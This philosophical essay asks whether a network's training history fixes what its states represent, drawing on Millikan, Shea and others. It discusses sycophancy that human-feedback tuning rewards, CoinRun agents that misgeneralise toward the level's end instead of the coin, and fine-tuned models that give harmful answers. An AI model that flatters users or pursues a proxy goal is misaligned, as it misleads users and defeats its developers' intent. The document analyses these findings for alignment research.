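Defenders of the argument from human feedback can point out that every learner gets its reward through some intermediate signal. When a rat learns where to find food, the taste of the food triggers chemical changes in its brain that reinforce what it did. We don't conclude that the rat's states represent those chemicals. The signal matters because it depends on something else, as do the approval of a drug-sniffing dog's handler and the reports of the fruit sorter's taster. If raters approve of answers because the answers are true, then truth explains why the model's states persisted, and approval is just the means by which truth had that effect.

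I think this is a good reply to the claim that a state must be about approval simply because approval came last in the chain.

The appeal to feedback works only where truth made the difference to raters' choices. In the 100 comparisons, raters chose the true answer 95% of the time when it agreed with the user and 40% of the time when it did not. If they had chosen it in 19 of the 20 comparisons where it conflicted with the user's view, the two rates would be equal, b (the weight on agreement with the user) would be zero, and truth alone would explain their choices. A majority for truth is not enough, because if they had chosen it in 14 of those 20, b would still be about 1.05 and tuning would favour agreement with the user as well as accuracy.

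The raters also have to stay reliable as the model changes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people misjudged 31.3% of the programs before tuning and 45.7% afterwards. Raters who can judge a model's early answers may be poor judges of its later ones. Most selected-effect theorists give more weight to the recent past, so the later, less reliable feedback would matter more.

Whether a verdict for a false answer is an error also depends on what the verdict is for. The rat's pleasure in food has an evolved function, and a calorie-free sweetener can trigger it mistakenly. Some human verdicts have a comparable function. Wen and colleagues trained 45 people to judge answers to questions and kept 35, removing those who were too inaccurate, particularly if they agreed blindly with the model. The remaining people's verdicts are supposed to indicate which answer is correct, so a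 verdict for a false answer is an error. A thumbs-up usually indicates only that someone liked an answer, so it still fulfils its function when the answer is false.

The defence is therefore strong for a question such as the capital of Australia, if raters look up the answer and are instructed to reward accuracy. It is weak if they share the user's misconception, because the false answer then looks true to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens most when people rate the answers to their own questions, and that using separate raters would make models less sycophantic.

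## Whether training history settles how a concept applies to new cases

Even raters who always chose the true answer could judge only a limited number of answers, and the trained network is later used on cases unlike any they judged. If training gives a network's states their contents, those contents must also apply to new cases, or the states would mean nothing there. Ruth Millikan's work on functions in animals shows how a history can determine a function that applies to cases outside that history.

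### Functions that cover new cases

A chameleon can match a colour that no chameleon has ever sat on before. None of its ancestors survived by turning that colour, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured turning it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, replies that the mechanism in the chameleon's skin does the same thing every time, which is to make the skin match the background. She calls this a relational function, meaning a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. (The example is simplified, since Roloff notes that chameleons may also change colour to signal to each other.)

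On a brown branch, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin brown. Millikan calls this an adapted function, because it follows from the relational function and the present surroundings. The brown colour then has a function of its own, hiding the chameleon, which it derives from the mechanism that made it. Roloff states the conditions for a derived function exactly. A product has the derived function F₂ if and only if:

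- its producer has both F₁ and F₂ as functions;
- the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁;
- the producer made this product in roughly the way that explains how it has performed F₁ successfully in the past.

The word "roughly" allows for false beliefs. Without it, a belief-forming mechanism could never give a false belief any function, because false beliefs do not form in exactly the same way as true ones.

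A learned rule could give a network's states content in the same way. Suppose a robot learns to drive to a lamp. One unit in its network responds to the lamp's direction, and the robot turns by an angle, in radians, equal to the unit's activity. During training the lamp is always 2°, 4°, 6°, 8° or 10° to the right, and the robot reaches the lamp when the unit's activity matches the lamp's direction. When the lamp is later placed at 7°, the unit's activity is 0.122, a value it never had in training, but it represents the lamp as 7° to the right.

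| Item | General function | Function on one occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's skin mechanism | Make the skin match the background | Turn the skin brown |
| Bee's dance | Make other bees fly in the direction that matches the dance | Send them south-south-west |
| Robot's direction unit | Make the robot turn towards the lamp | Make it turn 7° |

Shea reaches the same conclusion about such cases. If learning produces a mechanism that follows a regular mapping, intermediate values have contents even if they never came up during learning.

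Under this rule, a network can also be wrong about a new case. Suppose the robot's unit has actually learned to compute the sine of the lamp's angle. When the lamp is at 10°, this puts the robot's aim off by only 0.05°, so training never corrected it. But when the lamp is at 60°, the unit's activity is 0.87, and the robot turns by only about 50°. The activity represents the lamp as being at about 50°, because that is where the lamp would have to be for the turn to succeed. This representation is false, even though the unit has generalised smoothly from its training.

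This verdict assumes that the unit's function covers lamps at 60°, although training never went past 10°. Millikan defends such assumptions by requiring us to describe functions as generally as the explanation of past success allows. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which fruit flies live in great heat for many generations and evolve thick skins. The skins would keep out cold in the same way, so Sober says that their function is insulation rather than protection from heat. Similarly, if a car leaves an asphalt road and hits an embankment, it crashed because it left the road, and the asphalt is not part of the explanation. The 10° limit on the robot's training lamps is likewise not part of the explanation of its success, since the robot reached the lamps by turning towards them.

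The requirement also bears on a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Any finite record of sums fits the rule for addition, but it also fits a rule that gives the same answers for all the numbers anyone has added so far and the answer 5 for anything larger. The puzzle is what makes it true that an adding machine with this record is adding. On Millikan's approach, the clause about larger numbers does not help explain why the machine's past answers were useful, so it is not part of the machine's function.

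Training history does not settle new cases, however, when a system has only memorised its answers. Millikan notes that if an adding machine looks up every answer in a huge table, no general principle explains its correct answers, and it has no relational function of adding. Similarly, if the robot had simply memorised five responses, its history would not settle how its representation applies to a lamp at 7°. How far a network's history settles new cases therefore depends partly on how the network works internally. Othello-GPT's success with openings missing from its training is evidence that it uses a general method.

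### From new values to new concepts

A bee's dance can indicate a new place, but it can only indicate places. For this reason, Garson doubts that derived functions can explain how people think about things that played no role in evolution, such as communism. According to Roloff, this shows only that bees have a limited system. Relational functions can be much more flexible. Millikan's example is the sea otter, whose young learn to eat whatever their mothers eat. This learning mechanism gives one pup a state whose function is to make it eat sea urchins, and another pup a state whose function is to make it eat abalones.

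Roloff suggests that people have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time forms a concept whose function is to collect information about democracies. The concept doesn't need its own history of selection, because it gets its function from a mechanism that has one.

This could also give functions to the short-lived activations that a prompt produces in a language model. Training text often defines a term and then goes on to use it. Suppose training kept a mechanism because it tracked whatever such passages defined. If a prompt then says that a "florp" is an umbrella with a broken spoke, the activations for "florp" could have the derived function of tracking those umbrellas. (Butlin would presumably say that they track how the text uses the word.)

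In these examples, history singles out one relation, such as matching the background or pointing at the lamp. A harder problem arises when two relations held on every past occasion.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game that OpenAI released in 2018 to test how well AI agents play levels they have not seen. A character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

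In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the agent uses them to pursue something its trainers did not intend.

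A little arithmetic shows why training did not prevent this. Suppose a fraction f of the training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. In a fraction q of those levels, an agent that heads for the end happens to touch the coin on its way. If collecting the coin earns 10 points, an otherwise perfect agent that heads for the coin earns an average of

10f(1 − q)

points more per level than one that heads for the end. In the original training f was 0, so neither kind of agent had an advantage. If f = 0.02 and q = 0.5, the agent that heads for the coin gains an extra 0.1 points per level. This is only 1% of the reward, but it always favours the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels considerably reduced the failures.

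As with the fruit sorter, we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour what its states represent. Suppose one of its states picks out a place in the level and makes the agent head there, so that it both describes and directs. If this state picks out the end of a new level while the coin is in the middle, is the state wrong?

### Was it the coin or the end?

Philosophers call two properties coextensive if they always occur together. Shea replied to Fodor that selection can still favour one of them if the two have different effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theories count properties with all the same effects as one property, so there would be no second property for selection to favour instead.

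The coin and the end of the level do have different effects, because the game gives the agent points for touching the coin and none for reaching the end. If the designers had left the coin out of one level, the agent would have earned nothing by reaching the end. They never did so, but that doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that a heart's pumping and its noise always go together. On this argument, the state represents the place it picks out as the coin's location, and is wrong in the new level.

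This content also explains why the agent does badly there. Shea objects that Neander's view cannot properly explain why a toad fares badly after moving to a place full of small dark things that are not prey. If the toad's state means only "small, dark and moving", the toad is right every time it snaps. Similarly, if the agent's state means "end of the level", the agent finds what it represents but gets no reward.

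Millikan's requirement of generality counts against combining the two properties in CoinRun and saying that the state means "coin at the end of the level". A coin earned the same points wherever it was, so its position doesn't belong in the explanation, just as the asphalt doesn't belong in the explanation of the crash. The philosopher Nicholas Agar combined properties in a similar way when he took the frog's state to mean "small, dark, moving food".

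The case for "end of the level" starts from the fact that the agent got the coin by going to the end, so the end was not a side effect like the noise of the heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The animal can then take up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, eat better in summer and have more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and each seems to be part of its function.

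Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) use Millikan's example of the hoverfly to make a related point. A male hoverfly steers by a rule that relates his direction of flight to the speed at which his target's image crosses his retina. This proximal rule serves the distal rule "if you see a female, catch her". Following the proximal rule sometimes makes him miss the female, for instance in wind, but selection still favours flies that follow it. The CoinRun agent's proximal rule could be "head for the end", in which case it follows that rule but breaks its distal rule when it runs past the coin.

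Different states in the agent could therefore have different contents. In Shea's theory, the state that directs the agent represents the coin, because the state's match with the end of the level explains the agent's success only if we add that the coin was there. An earlier state that detects the wall at the end could still represent the wall, much as the fruit sorter's colour unit represents redness. The agent would then be right about the wall but wrong about the coin. Shea adds that states with different effects on later processing will usually have different contents, because this better explains how the system works. If one state does both jobs, Shea's theory still supports the coin as its content, while Neander's supports whatever visible feature the state responds to.

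### When the history does not choose

One can also argue that no fact settles the matter. Millikan says that a function requires a correlation between a trait and its effects, and that a correlation needs negative instances as well as positive ones. In CoinRun, no agent reached the coin without the end, or the end without the coin. Training depended on the contrast between agents that reached both and agents that reached neither because they fell or ran into an enemy.

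This does not seem enough to defeat the argument from causes, since the game's program gave the points for the coin in every successful run. But the argument would be much stronger if a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, because the agents' history would then include runs that reached the end and earned nothing.

Even if the state is about coins, its training history may not settle what counts as one. The game gives points when the character touches an object with a certain label in the program. This object appears on the screen as a gold disc, so colour and shape were both signs of it in training, but neither affected the points. Suppose a new level contains a silver coin and a gold star, neither of which has the label. If the state is about the label, neither object counts as a coin. If it is about some kind of thing in the picture, nothing in training determines whether colour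 or shape matters more.

Langosco and colleagues gave agents a similar choice. They trained the agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally preferred the gem, which shows how they generalised but doesn't make the gem the correct choice.

Shea limits the candidates by requiring contents that can feature in causal explanations. Every fly that a frog's ancestors caught was close enough for light from it to reach them, but "fly close enough for its light to reach me" is not a good candidate for the content of the frog's state. Contents with an arbitrary "or", such as "coin in training levels or end in later ones", are also poor candidates. But this requirement doesn't settle whether the content is "gold thing" or "round thing", since both are ordinary properties with effects of their own. It may also help less in a game than in nature,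 since a game's designers can make any label they like the cause of a reward.

Shea accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems and describes the frog's state as representing something "flyish". Either the state means both "fly" and "flying nutritious object", or it has one content that people have no exact word for. The second option is a modest version of Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that AI systems may have contents no human language can express.

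He expects the range of possible meanings to narrow as a system uses a state for more purposes. A language model that uses its concept of a coin to discuss shopping, archaeology and magic tricks has far more in its history to separate coins from gold things than the CoinRun agent does. The meanings of a system's states also constrain each other. Shea discusses a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, depending on which one earns a reward. One state might mean that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant colour overall. Another state, which registers what earns the reward, is indeterminate in the same way. The two meanings have to match, because otherwise they would not explain the system's choices.

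Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that teleosemanticists can accept indeterminacy as a real feature of some representations rather than a failure of the theory. He calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having each of two or more contents, and he calls the set of these contents the representation's indeterminacy profile. A profile with several contents still excludes almost all others. If the profile of the CoinRun agent's state contains just "coin there" and "end there", we could call the state accurate when it is accurate on both readings and inaccurate when it is inaccurate on both.

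| The place the state picks out | "Coin there" | "End there" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end, with the coin there | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| The end, with the coin elsewhere | inaccurate | accurate | unsettled |
| A coin in the middle of the level | accurate | inaccurate | unsettled |
| An enemy in the middle of the level | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |

The agent can still make mistakes, but the verdict is missing in exactly the cases that worry its developers.

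Coelho Mollo and Millière's dismissal of worries about determinacy seems fair for the training itself. A researcher can explain the agent's success without choosing between the coin and the end of the level, since the agent reached both. To predict what it will do in new levels, the researcher can test it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also want content to set a standard of accuracy, and the choice between the two contents still matters for that, because testing the agent's behaviour doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake.

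### Keeping more than one interpretation open

A developer can prepare the agent for new cases before philosophers agree on what its state means. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, works on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept from the situations in which people defined it to new ones. He looks for several interpretations that fit the training data, instead of relying on the one training happens to produce. The system can then ask a person which is right, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

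To find such interpretations, a developer could train two predictors together and minimise

E₁ + E₂ + λA,

where E₁ and E₂ are their errors on the training examples, and A measures how often they agree about new examples that nobody has labelled. The positive number λ determines how strongly the training discourages agreement. In CoinRun, one predictor might learn that coins earn points and the other that reaching the end does. Both would make no errors on the original levels, but they would disagree about levels with the coin elsewhere.

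In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied concept extrapolation to the game CoinRun, and they report that their agent solved the problem without any information about rewards in the new levels. But an approach like this can distinguish two interpretations only if the system has some examples on which they differ. It also doesn't discover which interpretation the training history favours, and when the system asks a person which one to use, that person is making a new decision.

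Other experiments show that agents trained on the same examples can generalise differently. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze with the yellow line. They concluded that the agents found their goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. When they repeated the training and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements, an agent's preferences could change.

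Two such agents may prefer different objects. If content depends only on what earned rewards, their states must still have the same content, so either at least one agent is making a mistake or the content is indeterminate. On Neander's view, the contents could differ, because the agents are sensitive to different features.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, separated two traits that always occurred together in training. They trained a language model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. They explain that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model during training. This fits a selected-effect account well,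 because the prompt had already removed most of the error that would have favoured a state that produced Spanish without an instruction.

Blocking some of a model's internal directions can also change how it generalises. In one test in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used models that start to give harmful answers to general questions after training on a narrow task. They identified directions that seemed to correspond to unwanted concepts and removed them from the activations during training. This made harmful answers ten times rarer, although the training examples were the same.

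A list of examples and rewards therefore doesn't determine how a network will generalise. We can predict much more from a fuller history that includes the prompts and the starting weights, but predicting what a model will do with a new case doesn't settle how it should treat that case.

### From a function to a reason

A hypothetical camera enforces the rule "no vehicles in the park", an example the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958. Its network was trained on pictures to stop cars and motorcycles and let pedestrians through. All the vehicles in training were heavy and had motors. Then someone arrives on an electric scooter, which is light but has a motor.

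Suppose further research settles the content of the network's state by showing that training kept the state because it tracked motors, and that weight made no difference. The network's concept then applies to the scooter, and if the state stays off, that is an error. Does it follow that the camera should keep the scooter out?

Training history doesn't settle how a concept applies to new cases, because a state's function only sets a standard of success for that state. Millikan calls functions normative only in the sense that they provide a measure from which things can depart. An average is a norm in this sense, and so is the regularity behind the remark that it ought to be sunny tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists generally hold that a function alone doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

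Addiction shows why having a function doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. On Garson's theory, a drug such as nicotine can give connections in a person's brain the function of making the person seek more of the drug. Garson and Papineau think that Millikan's theory cannot ascribe this function, because the drug bypasses the normal route by which rewards shape behaviour. Roloff replies that Millikan's theory can, since a product can have a derived function even if its producer made it in only roughly the normal way. Even if the connections have this function, it would not give the person a reason to take more nicotine.

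People who use a representation often have a reason to want it to be accurate, but that reason comes from what they want to do with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may be better off with a predator detector that gives many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal. Even a perfectly accurate state may track something its users don't care about. The park authority could find that the camera detects motors without error and still decide that it should have been detecting danger to children.

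The camera's function can settle what to do about the scooter only with a further premise, such as that the authority should keep applying the rule as the training examples did. There may be good reasons to accept that premise. Visitors may have planned around the way the camera has worked so far. The people who labelled the pictures may also have understood the rule's purpose, in which case the function preserves some of their judgement. But if they were careless, or approved whatever pleased their manager, the function preserves those faults instead. The decision also depends on the rule's purpose, since keeping the park quiet is a reason to let the scooter in, while preventing collisions may be a reason to keep it out.

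On Williams's account, the camera's function comes from what people use it for. If the authority uses it to prevent collisions, failing to detect a dangerous scooter is an error, whatever the training favoured. This kind of function is closer to a reason, because the standard comes from an aim the authority already has. But a bad aim would also give the camera a function, as when someone uses it to find scooters to steal. An aim can also be too vague to settle a case, as when the authority has never considered whether a slow scooter is dangerous.

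If content depends on later correction, as Buckner proposes, then how a concept applies to new cases depends on which errors the system would come to detect. A CoinRun agent that kept learning in levels with the coin in random places would probably come to track the coin, but further training in the original levels, where the coin is always at the end, would never require it to distinguish the coin from that location. People have reason to follow the direction of correction only if the corrections respond to something that matters. An agent whose predictions kept improving could simply be getting better at finding gold-coloured things.

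The public language can settle some cases that training leaves open. A silver coin is a coin in English, so a language model whose word "coin" has its public meaning is wrong to say otherwise, even if every coin in its training text was gold. The CoinRun agent uses no words, so English does not settle the content of its state. Speakers also have a reason to use words as others do, because they want to be understood. But ordinary English may leave open whether an electric scooter is a vehicle. Even if English settles that question, the park authority can keep the word and change the rule.
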